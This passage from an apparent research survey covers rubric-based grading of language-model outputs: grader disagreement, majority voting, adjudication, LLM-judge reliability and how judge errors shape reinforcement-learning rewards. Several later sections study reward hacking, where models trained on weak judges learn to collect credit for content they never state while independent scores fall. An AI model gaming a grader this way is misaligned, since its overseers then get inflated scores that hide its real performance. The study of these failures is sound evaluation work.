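Huang and colleagues told their annotators to accept a clear paraphrase but not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Under this rule, the answer about the locked muscle would probably fail. Graders could still disagree on harder cases, because it can be unclear where a paraphrase ends and an inference begins, and experts may find it hard to ignore what they know.

In CHARM-100, disagreements about factual accuracy typically arose when one annotation treated an omission as a factual gap and the other didn't. For example, a letter that gives the new rent but leaves out the date contains no false statement. It is "factually accurate" unless accuracy includes completeness, which the item doesn't specify. Rao and Callison-Burch also wrote responses in which each statement is true but the arrangement supports a false conclusion. Graders would disagree on such a response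 if some checked each statement separately and others judged the overall message.

Graders can disagree even on items that ask them to count, because they first have to agree on what to count. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) studied 631 German-language student answers in economics and medicine, each scored by two to five trained raters. One economics item gives a point for each comprehensible argument, up to four. If a student writes that a wind park would bring the town jobs and tax revenue, one rater may count two arguments and another a single argument about money.

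Baumartz and colleagues group that item with coherence because both concern structure and require the rater to consider the whole text. They put items such as whether the student reaches a conclusion in a separate group, because the rater only has to find a particular element. For nearly every item in the medicine tasks, the rater checks whether the student has named something, such as a diagnosis, test or treatment. But when an item requires a "plausible" sign of complications, the rater has to decide what is plausible.

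*Items that control other items.* The same rubric begins with an item asking whether the student engaged seriously with the task. If a rater marks it "no", every other item automatically gets the lowest value. Raters marked it "yes" in 94% of cases, so it seldom causes disagreement. When two raters split on it, they also disagree on every other item for which the rater who marked it "yes" gave credit, including whether the student named the right diagnosis.

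## What should be done when graders split on an item?

Suppose three graders mark a letter to the tenant. Two of them find that it states the new rent, and two find it courteous. A majority vote marks both items "met", but the disagreements can have different causes. The letter either gives the figure of 1,236 euros or it doesn't, so at least one grader has made a mistake about the rent. On tone, all three may have read the letter carefully but expect different things from a landlord.

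### Voting on a fact

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority can be trusted to pick the correct one of two answers. His two conditions, as given in Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, are that each voter is right more often than wrong and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

If three graders are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such graders, it is right 94.2% of the time.

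The 89.6% averages unanimous and split votes. The graders agree on 52% of letters, and their unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time (0.512 out of 0.520). They split on the other 48%, and the majority is then right only 80% of the time (0.384 out of 0.480). A 2–1 vote is thus no more reliable than a single grader's, because one of the two matching votes cancels the dissenting one. A 1–1 tie gives no evidence for either verdict, and Borgohain and Mariathas point out that most splits in HealthBench are ties, since nearly every case had two physicians.

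Voting also helps less when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose that on some letters all three graders rely on the same cue and so reach the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that they judge the other letters independently.

| Share of letters on which the graders move together | Majority is right | Gain over one grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 9.6 points |
| 25% | 87.2% | 7.2 points |
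| 50% | 84.8% | 4.8 points |
| 100% | 80.0% | None |

Discussion between graders can make a majority vote less accurate, because graders may copy each other. If three graders each judge a yes-or-no item correctly 80% of the time and work independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them each have a 50% chance of copying the third, the majority is right 82.4% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a harder problem, which remains even if the graders never speak to each other. Some cases contain misleading evidence that everybody sees. A letter might give the rent as 1,263 euros, with two digits swapped, and a grader who is skimming will probably pass it. If one letter in ten is a trap like this, and each grader is right on 35% of the traps and 85% of the other letters, then each grader is right 80% of the time overall. The majority of three is right on about 87%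 of all letters but only 28% of the traps, which is worse than a single grader. A panel of a thousand would get nearly every trap wrong.

For the item on rent, then, checking the letter against the reference again is better than getting a third and fourth opinion. Votes are more useful when rechecking takes a lot of work, such as when graders must determine whether a 30-page report covers a point.

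### Voting on a standard

Condorcet's result assumes that one answer is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast tracking the truth with fairly representing people's views, and a vote on courtesy may only be able to represent views.

Suppose 60% of all readers would find a particular letter courteous. A panel of three readers, chosen at random and deciding by majority vote, would return "met" 64.8% of the time and "not met" 35.2%, so the verdict depends heavily on who is on the panel. A panel of 101 would return "met" about 98% of the time. This verdict is very stable, but it doesn't reflect the 40% of readers who would find the letter discourteous.

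Taking the majority vote on each item can also produce a total score that no grader would have given. Suppose three graders mark a letter on clarity, courtesy and giving a reason, worth 4 points each, and each grader fails it on a different item. All three items pass by 2–1, so the letter gets 12 out of 12, although each grader would have given it 8.

Some judgment items can be reworded as questions with a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union seems to ask for a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country seems to ask for a fact. Similarly, "is this letter courteous?" could become "would most tenants find this letter courteous?" The answer for the letter above is yes, and the jury calculation applies again. But graders will probably guess other people's taste from their own, and that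 kind of shared error weakens a vote.

### Adding a third grader

The most common way to handle a split is *adjudication*, in which another person decides. In the human check of *DRBench Pro*, a third annotator chose the label based on the relevant passages of the report whenever the first two disagreed. Huang and colleagues instead averaged ratings of a whole report's breadth, depth and quality. Three experts scored each report from 1 to 10, and the average became the human reference even when the experts disagreed.

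Clinical trials use a similar method for medical images. *The 2 + 1 paradigm* describes several large trials of treatments for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in which a doctor at the trial site and an independent specialist each score a video of the bowel. If their scores differ, another specialist, working blind, also reads the video. Gottlieb and Hussain (2015) worked out a voting theory for this method in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*.

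Calling a third grader only when the first two disagree saves readings. If each grader is right 80% of the time, the first two agree on 68% of cases, so the method needs an average of 2.32 readings per case instead of 3. Accuracy is 89.6%, the same as when three graders read every case, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. If the third grader is an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 94.4%. Even a perfect adjudicator can't raise it above 96%, because in 4% of cases the first two graders make the same mistake and nobody calls the adjudicator.

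Adjudicators can also record why graders split. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests AI on the records of patients with a bone marrow cancer. A senior haematologist settled the disagreements and sorted them into five categories, including slips that wouldn't change a clinical decision and different conclusions that would lead to different care. Sorting them this way shows how many of the splits matter. The researchers excluded a question if both original annotators had abstained or if the haematologist couldn't answer it. That is reasonable, but it leaves the test with fewer of the uncertain questions that doctors face.

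*LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions, has no adjudicator. One physician labels each question, another inspects the label, and any discrepancy goes back to the first until they agree. Of 1,407 questions, 109 needed a second round and 12 a third. It's hard to know how reliable this agreement is, because the inspector sees the label from the start and either physician can give in just to end the argument.

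None of these projects compares its adjudicated labels with a better standard, so the gains above are calculated rather than measured. The calculations don't apply to judgment items. A third reader who breaks a tie on courtesy adds their own taste and discards the outvoted grader's.

### Keeping only the items experts agree on

An author can instead try to prevent splits by filtering items in advance. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, kept a candidate item only if at least two of three experts voted for it. HealthBench has a Consensus subset built from items that physicians validated together, which covers 3,671 of the original 5,000 conversations according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

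Filters like these test whether experts want an item in the rubric, not whether they will agree on whether a response meets it. *RubricsTree* (2026), which trains a model on the Consensus subset, calls its items "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters" and therefore a reliable training signal. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on these 34 items in 22.5% of cases. *RubricsTree* gives emergency referral as an example of strong agreement, but physicians split on it in 25.8% of cases, above the average.

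Filtering can also remove important items, even when it works as intended. If only one of three experts knows about a rare but dangerous drug interaction, the other two may vote to drop the item that mentions it. The remaining items are likely to be the ones every expert already had in mind.

### Recording the pass rate

A *pass rate* replaces the binary verdict with the share of graders who said "met". The table shows how this affects the scores of three letters when courtesy is worth 4 points.

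| Readers who find the letter courteous | Points by majority | Points by pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.6 |

A majority vote gives the first two letters the same score, though the second offends eight times as many readers as the first, and it scores the second and third letters the full 4 points apart. Training on majority votes would not push a model from the second letter toward the first.

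However, a pass rate needs many graders. With three, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and an estimate of a true rate of 60% has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With 25 graders, the standard error is still about 10 points. With only a few graders, researchers can instead report each expert's results separately, so readers can see whether a result holds for all of them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports separate pass rates for two experts who audited 272 medical rubric items, and leaves their disagreements unresolved.

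A pass rate makes little sense for a checkable item. If two out of three graders find the new rent in a letter, at least one grader has made a mistake, because the letter either states the rent or doesn't. Partial credit would only pass the graders' mistakes on to the model.

### Scoring groups of users separately

A pass rate of 60% can hide disagreement between two groups of graders. Suppose a landlord's letter to a tenant opens with "Hi Anna", and half the graders are under 30 and half are over 60. If 90% of the younger graders and 30% of the older ones find it courteous, the overall rate is 60%, which describes neither group. Separate pass rates for the two age groups would be more useful to a landlord who knows the tenant's age.

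Keeping separate scores requires a way to tell a group's view from careless marking. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew the right answers, the model recovered them better than traditional ways of combining labels. This result doesn't show that real groups of readers differ as neatly as simulated ones.

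The method also requires someone to decide which groups count, and each group needs enough graders. A company that trains one model for everyone still has to choose how much weight to give each group, a decision that a single majority vote would have hidden.

### Dropping the item

An author who can't get graders to agree on an item may delete it. This removes the noise, but it also shifts the rubric toward items that a program can check. Without "has a courteous tone", the positive weights in the tenant rubric add up to 28, and the share that a program can award rises from 63% to 71%. The model then gets no reward for courtesy beyond not threatening eviction, even though readers who disagree about one borderline letter would agree about most others. Deleting an item is easier to justify when graders also split on clear cases, or when nobody can say what the item was for.

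Before dropping a disputed item, the rubric's author should check whether the graders lacked information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split about twice as often when a conversation left out context, so adding a fact to the prompt may resolve a split that looked like a difference of opinion. Han and Kim's results suggest that rewording the item is a less certain remedy.

### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

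In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty criticised the older habit of treating disagreement as noise and removing it when building datasets. As Borgohain and Mariathas summarise their argument, people disagree because content is ambiguous, guidelines are underspecified and annotators differ. A single "true" label discards evidence about all three.

In 2021, Basile and colleagues extended the argument from labels to evaluation. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes how later competitions applied this by comparing the distribution of labels a system predicts with the distribution people gave. One measure is the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the absolute differences between the two. If 60% of readers find a letter courteous and 40% don't, a judge that predicts 65% and 35% is at a distance of 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.1. A judge that predicts 95%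 and 5% is at 0.7, although both judges would be correct if scored against the majority label.

The strongest evidence for keeping disagreement is work the same paper cites by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and that noise alone couldn't explain it, even though one might have expected the task to have a right answer.

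In expert work there is a good case for a single standard. A patient gets one treatment plan, so somebody has to decide between two doctors, and the decision should rest on evidence rather than on a count of opinions. Medicine often has a written standard to appeal to. The paper *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 items of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines:

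| Finding | Items |
|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the item | 881 |
| The guideline has nothing on the point | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts the item | 28 |
| The guideline reports no consensus or a gap in the evidence | 9 |
| The item isn't clinical (formatting, for example) | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical items, 89% have a standard outside the graders' own judgment, and 28 (2.8%) were classified as contradicting the evidence. A language model sorted the items, with manual checks, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, so the real number of contradictions could be quite different. Where a contradiction is real, a majority of physicians who wrote or endorsed the item would be overriding the evidence.

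But the 150 non-clinical items have no guideline. It seems best to apply a single standard to whatever a reference can settle and record the split for the rest. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise to fix, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal to record, with tasks on a spectrum between the two.

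A split on a single item can involve both a legitimate difference of opinion and a misunderstanding of the rubric. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a coauthor who hadn't worked with the community participants applied rubrics based on their views. Agreement with the other annotator varied widely and was particularly low for images of a guide cane. Some of the coauthor's readings differed from what the rubric's designer had meant because the coauthor lacked the context. Recording those readings as legitimate differences of opinion would have given a misunderstanding the same standing as the community's own view.

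### A split with two causes

Suppose the letter to the tenant ends, "If you would rather move out, I will not hold you to the notice period." Ten graders grade the letter's tone, and six find it courteous. Of the other four, one objects that the letter never thanks the tenant, and another that it opens with money. The remaining two write that the landlord threatens to evict her.

The letter actually offers to let her leave early, so both graders misread it, and the error affected their verdicts on a judgment item. Recording a 60% pass rate would treat their misreading as a disagreement about courtesy. Deleting the two votes would also be wrong, since nobody knows how those graders would mark the letter if they read it correctly.

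*VariErr NLI* (2024) shows a way to separate the two causes. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged all the explanations in a second round, including their own. A label counted as an error only if the people who gave it no longer accepted any of their explanations for it. To apply this to the letter, the author would ask every grader for a reason and a quotation, then have them mark the letter again without seeing the others' votes.

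One of the two graders rereads the letter, finds no threat, and changes to "met". The other withdraws the word "evict" but still fails the letter, because mentioning a move in a letter about rent feels like pressure to leave. This verdict is now a judgment about what the sentence implies, and it stands. The pass rate is 70%.

The graders who passed the letter have to give reasons too. If one of them had skipped the last sentence and changes to "not met" after reading it, the rate goes back to 60%, even though two of the ten verdicts have changed.

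*VariErr NLI* relies on graders to notice their own mistakes, but a grader who wrongly believes that the letter threatens eviction would confirm the error. So when a grader's reason makes a claim about the text, somebody else should check that claim against the letter. Other reasons shouldn't be checked this way. If one grader thinks a rent letter should thank somebody and nine disagree, the disagreement doesn't make that grader's standard an error.

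The author can also detect a misreading more easily by checking the rubric's separate item for threatening eviction. Graders who misread the last sentence will probably have marked that item "met" as well, taking 6 points off the letter's score in addition to the 4 for tone. When the same graders are in the minority on both items, the author should look for a misreading before treating the split on tone as a difference in taste.

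## How well do language-model judges grade each kind of item?

The few studies that separate checkable items from judgment items partly support the expectation that model judges do well on the first kind and worse on the second. However, one of the most striking gaps disappears after a correction for chance agreement.

### Do judges do worse on judgment items?

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plan with the original model's and chose the better one on each of five qualities. Three leading models of 2025 judged the same pairs of plans on the same qualities. The table gives the share of goals on which each model matched the experts' majority, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

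| Quality | Experts chose the trained model's plan | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% | 83.6% (0.33) | 83.8% (0.26) | 78.0% (−0.09) |
| Soundness | 72.5% | 80.5% (0.32) | 77.3% (0.03) | 69.6% (0.05) |
| Better predicted outcomes | 73.4% | 78.6% (0.41) | 75.6% (0.01) | 55.4% (−0.05) |
| Feasibility | 36.4% | 70.9% (0.23) | 62.8% (0.16) | 73.3% (0.20) |
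| Clear to execute | 43.7% | 65.8% (0.33) | 50.0% (0.09) | 64.1% (0.22) |

Goel and colleagues point out that judges agree with experts more often on the more objective quality, addressing the requirements (78 to 84%), than on clarity (50 to 66%). But the experts preferred the trained model's plan on requirements about 77% of the time, so a judge could match them about that often by always choosing that plan. On clarity, the experts were much closer to an even split, so always choosing it would match them much less often. Kappa, which corrects for this, averages 0.17 on requirements and 0.21 on clarity. The margins of error on the kappas for overall preference are about 0.2, so the data don't show that judges do better on one quality than the other.

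These figures also concern choices between two plans, a different task from marking a single item as met or not met. Wang and colleagues tested judges on single items, and the table gives the judges' macro F1 against the experts' verdicts for each of the study's three categories.

| Judge | Extraction | Reasoning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | 79.8 | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering at once | 79.2 | 74.5 | 67.7 |
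| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 80.1 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning first | 81.3 | 77.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 |

Judges that had to answer yes or no without reasoning first scored 11 to 14 points lower on style than on extraction. Reasoning first closed most of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-OSS-120B did best on style, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained only two points on style from reasoning. The style category is small and partly made up of formatting rules, so these results are weak evidence of how well judges grade judgment items, such as whether a letter is courteous.

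The subject of the task mattered more than the category. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 22 points higher on physics items (90.2) than on chemistry items (68.2), while its three category scores were within three points of one another. Part of the gap between subjects may come from different pass rates, which affect macro F1, but a judge that is reliable on facts in one field may not be reliable on facts in another.

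A judge can make noticeably more errors than a person even on items that people grade almost identically. In the Brazilian exam benchmark, Santos and colleagues had the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 mark the same 200 items as their two reviewers. The model disagreed with one reviewer on 21 items and with the other on 26, while the reviewers disagreed with each other on 11. Its kappas with the reviewers were 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the two reviewers. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers had revised the judge's instructions over several rounds based on its disagreements with human annotations.

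### When judges agree with one another but not with people

Mukherjee and colleagues' study of Indian-language answers gives the clearest evidence of a difference between the two kinds of item. Five judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the same answers as the three human raters. The first three columns of numbers give average correlations between pairs of graders.

| Rubric | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges | Many judges and a person | Many people and another person |
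|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (verifiable) | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on task quality, 66% as much on hallucinations, and 58% as much on linguistic acceptability. Judge errors may not fully explain the low figure for hallucinations, because a judge with the correct facts would disagree with raters who had guessed.

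The judges agreed with one another on the two subjective rubrics about as much as people did, but their agreement partly reflected something other than what people valued. To a developer who saw only the "two judges" column, the scores would look as reliable as human ones.

The last two columns are estimates of what would happen if one averaged the scores of a very large panel. Suppose every pair of judges correlates at a, and every judge correlates with every person at b. The average score of k judges then correlates with one person's score at

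b × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)a))

As k grows, this approaches b/√a. For linguistic acceptability, the limit is 0.207/√0.356, or 0.35. An unlimited panel of such judges would therefore predict a person's score only about as well as one other person does, while an unlimited panel of people would reach 0.60. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared view rather than the human view.

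Comparing judges with the average of several people's scores, but people only with one another, can hide this gap. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with the average of all three people, the correlation on task quality rose to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but only because an average is less noisy than a single person's score. For a fair comparison, they set one person aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. The judges again agreed less with the average than people did on all three rubrics.

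The same pattern was stronger on a set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When judges chose the better of two answers, their kappa was 0.445 with one another but only 0.128 with people. They disagreed with people on answers involving access to healthcare, affordability, unnecessary medical treatment and emotional framing. For example, a human rater who knows that the nearest specialist is a day's journey away might mark down advice to see one, while a judge might consider the advice thorough. Training judges on human scores made them use more of the scale but raised their average correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13.

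The health questions have only one merged set of human scores, so it's impossible to tell how well the human graders agreed on them. Several of the judge models are also old. Newer ones may know more about Indian healthcare, but models trained on similar material could still miss the same things.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

Judges also passed items less readily than people did in a study by Goel and colleagues, where experts and three judges marked each plan against a ten-item rubric. The judges agreed with the expert majority 89 to 98% of the time when it had marked an item unmet, but only 22 to 49% of the time when it had marked the item met. On the trained model's plans, these figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the items, while the judges passed between 25% and 40%.

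The likely reason is that the judges applied a stricter standard. They could pass an item only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. The experts generally passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

The guidelines can turn a checkable item into a judgment item. For example, one item requires a method to be fully automated, which a reader can usually check in the plan, but the guidelines also require the judge to decide whether the automation is well justified and worth the effort. The judges agreed with one another fairly well on whether a plan handled everything the item mentioned (kappas of about 0.57 to 0.63), but less on whether the reasoning was well justified or the plan overlooked a flaw (kappas below 0.35).

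Sabiá-4 erred in the other direction. Most of its mistakes on the exam answers were passes where a reviewer had given a fail. Santos and colleagues consider slight leniency preferable for ranking models, and it does little harm to a ranking if it raises every model's score equally.

Both kinds of bias hurt training. A judge that fails nearly everything gives most letters in a group the same low score, which leaves few differences for the model to learn from. A lenient judge gives points for work the model hasn't done, and the model can learn to get points that way. Goel and colleagues found that the smaller models they could run themselves were often too lenient, and they had their training judge list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

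### Two verdict levels or three?

Sharma and colleagues found that judges grading research reports agreed less with human annotators when borderline items could be marked "partly met" for half the points. They compared three judges with nine annotators, first using all three levels and then counting every "partly met" as "not met". Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, a difference of 16 to 22 points. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating good reports from bad ones any better.

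The drop looks worse than it is. Suppose a person and a judge mark 100 items as follows.

| | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Person: partly met | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Person: not met | 4 | 6 | 10 |

With three levels, the F1 scores for the separate verdicts are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.50, so macro F1 is 0.53. If the lower two levels are merged, the scores are 0.80 and 0.70, and macro F1 is 0.75, even though the verdicts are the same. The middle level is rare and hard to match exactly, but it gets a third of the weight in the three-level score. Merging the levels also hides the 12 disagreements between "partly met" and "not met".

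For a reward, the size of the error in points matters. Suppose each item is worth 1 point. With three levels, the judge and the person differ by half a point on 28 items and by a full point on 8, for a total of 22 points. With two levels, they differ by a full point on 24 items, for a total of 24 points. In this example, partial credit makes the verdicts agree much less often but slightly reduces the total error in points.

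The three research systems that Sharma and colleagues graded finished in the same order either way:

| System | Score with partial credit | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The gaps between the systems are slightly larger without partial credit, which supports their conclusion, but three systems are too few to confirm it.

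An author can usually give partial credit on checkable items without adding a verdict between yes and no. If an item requires a letter to state the new rent and the date, the author can split it into two yes-or-no items, so a letter that states only the rent earns some of the points. Dixit and Hosseini's experiment showed that splitting changes the scores, so the author has to decide whether half the information deserves half the points.

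Courtesy is harder to split. If the item has only two levels, two nearly identical letters on either side of the judge's threshold differ by the full 4 points. A middle level reduces that difference to 2. The judge's verdicts on borderline letters will be unreliable either way, so a rubric author may reasonably keep the middle level for judgment items but should expect lower agreement.

### What a wrong verdict does in training

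When a benchmark averages thousands of verdicts, a few wrong ones largely cancel out, but in training the model can learn from each one. Suppose a model writes 16 letters that all deserve 24 points, and the judge gives two of them 4 extra points for a reason they don't contain. The group's average is 24.5 and its standard deviation is 1.32, so GRPO gives those two letters an advantage of +2.65 and the other fourteen −0.38. The wrong verdicts cause all the differences in score, so they determine everything the model learns from this group. If the two letters share a phrase such as "for the usual reasons", the model will use it more often.

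Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress comes from such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, with one judge supplying the rewards. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers but had no influence on the training. At every 25th training step, the researchers looked at *newly credited* items, meaning those that the training judge marked met at this check but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, counted by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

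exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training judge newly credits a letter to the tenant for stating the 3% rise (5 points), giving a reason (4) and using a courteous tone (4). All three reference judges reject the reason, and two of them reject the tone. The tone doesn't count toward the exploitation rate because one reference judge accepted it, so the rate is 4/13, or 31%.

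| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Training larger models doesn't solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, this time training models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

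In an ordinary accuracy test, the two judges' macro F1 scores differed by only four to six points. Against medical experts' verdicts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. In science, they scored 74.5 and 80.1. But during training, the number of times they wrongly gave credit differed roughly sevenfold.

The exploitation rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a model isn't changing, 70 of its 100 items are unmet, and the judge makes random mistakes on 10% of items at each check. The judge will newly credit about 6.3 unmet items (70 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 2.7 met items that it missed last time (30 × 0.1 × 0.9). The exploitation rate is then 70% (6.3 / 9), even though the model isn't exploiting the judge. The rate can therefore also rise because the model has run out of real improvements.

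Other results show that the weak judge harmed training. In the medical run, the weak judge's reward kept rising while the reference judges' score peaked at 0.38 and slipped to 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Random grading errors would not make one judge's reward keep rising while independent measures fell.

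It is less certain that the strong judge's 15 to 21% is all error. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections. But GPT-OSS-120B matched medical experts about as well as the reference judges, which scored 79.7 to 80.9, so the reference judges could be wrong when they disagree with it. The strict judges in the research-plan study also rejected many items that experts had passed, although they had the extra guidelines to apply.

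### Three recurring errors

To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a sentence explaining each of the 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They then grouped the sentences into three kinds of error. The table illustrates each kind with a letter that the judge wrongly passes.

| Error | Share | Example item | What the letter contains |
|---|---|---|---|
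| Partly met compound item | 36.0% | States the new rent and the date it starts | "The new rent is 1,236 euros", with no date |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | States that the rise is 3% | The old rent and the new rent, but no percentage |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | States that the new rent starts on 1 March | "The new rent will start in the spring" |

Most errors on compound items occurred when an item had two conditions and the response met only one. These errors made up 32.9% of all cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, even though its instructions were to fail an item if any part was unmet. Splitting such items should therefore help more than a firmer instruction.

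With implied content, the judge may infer a claim that the response never makes, as with the 3%, or accept a claim without the explanation that the item also requires. For example, an item may ask the letter to explain why the rent is rising by 3% in particular, and the judge may pass a letter that says only that the rent is rising by 3%. Loose matching includes accepting a related idea in place of the right one, such as the date by which the tenant must reply instead of the date on which the rent changes.

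All the examples in the table concern facts that a careful reader could check in seconds. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't split the errors by kind of item, but 70.6% of the weight in a sample of their medical rubrics went to items that check whether a particular fact appears. Many of the wrong credits must therefore have fallen on factual items. Judges can grade checkable items badly, which is one reason to use a program for the items that a program can decide. Even if every item were graded correctly, a model could still exploit what the rubric leaves out.

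The mix of errors barely changed between fields, during training, or between the weak and the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues think this consistency reflects a general limit of grading with rubrics. It may also reflect the method, since the same model described every error and the items came from similar rubrics.

### When the judge misses a judgment quality

The research-plan study shows what can happen when a judge is weak on a quality that needs judgment. The model that wrote the plans was trained on grades from a frozen copy of its original self. As training went on, the copy's grades for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in training, fell. The human experts' ratings were closer to Claude's. They found the trained model's plans more feasible than the original's only 36.4% of the time, although they preferred the trained model's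 plans overall.

Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores on separate test goals to decide when to stop training. After about step 120, the copy's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them, so they kept the version from step 100. The experts who complained about feasibility were judging that version, so stopping early limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

Many developers can't afford a panel of stronger judges at every check, and developers of the strongest models have no stronger judge to use. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable it finds each answer with and without the rubric in view. Averaged over the answers, the measure is

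gap = log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it never gave a reason to stop. The gap covers the answer as a whole, so it can't show which items the judge is getting wrong.

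## How are checkable items sent to programs and the rest to model judges?

Model judges often give credit for facts that a response doesn't state, so several research teams now leave as many verdicts as they can to programs. A program can compare two numbers without error, but it can't reliably find the new rent in a letter that also mentions the old one. Yu and colleagues at Huawei therefore use a language model to find the value in the response and a program to compare it with the correct one. A model judge marks the items that have no such value. They built the method, RLR3, for questions about images, such as reading a chart or solving a geometry problem from a diagram.

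### From item to verdict

Several models each draft a rubric for a question, and another model merges the drafts, keeping the items that most of them contain. Every item has five fields. Two items from the tenant rubric might look like this:

| Field | New rent | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Description | States the new monthly rent in euros | Has a courteous tone |
| Type | Essential | Additional |
| Weight, from 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
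| Verifier tag | Expression | None |
| Reference | 1236 | "Addresses the tenant politely and does not blame or pressure her" |

The first item's description omits the figure because the rubric writer's instructions forbid putting a correct value there. The tag names the program that will check the item, in this case the one for mathematical expressions. An item without a tag goes to the model judge.

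Suppose a model writes this letter: "Your rent of 1,200 euros will rise by 3% from 1 March, as maintenance costs have gone up. Please call me if you have any questions."

For the first item, a language model acting as the *extractor* receives the prompt text, the letter, the description and the tag, but not the reference. It writes a sentence or two of explanation and passes the value it finds to the program. This letter doesn't include the new rent, so the extractor should pass an empty value. The program compares that with 1236 and returns 0. If the letter gave the rent as "1,236 euros", the program would return 1.

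The same language model judges the second item. This time it receives the reference, and it returns 0, 0.5 or 1. The letter would probably get 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores, except that it is zero if the response fails an essential item.

Each item would be graded less accurately by the other method. A model judge given the figure 1236 could work out that 1,200 plus 3% is 1,236 and pass a letter that leaves the tenant to calculate the total. Errors of this kind, where a judge gives credit for content that is only implied, made up about a third of the wrong credits in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

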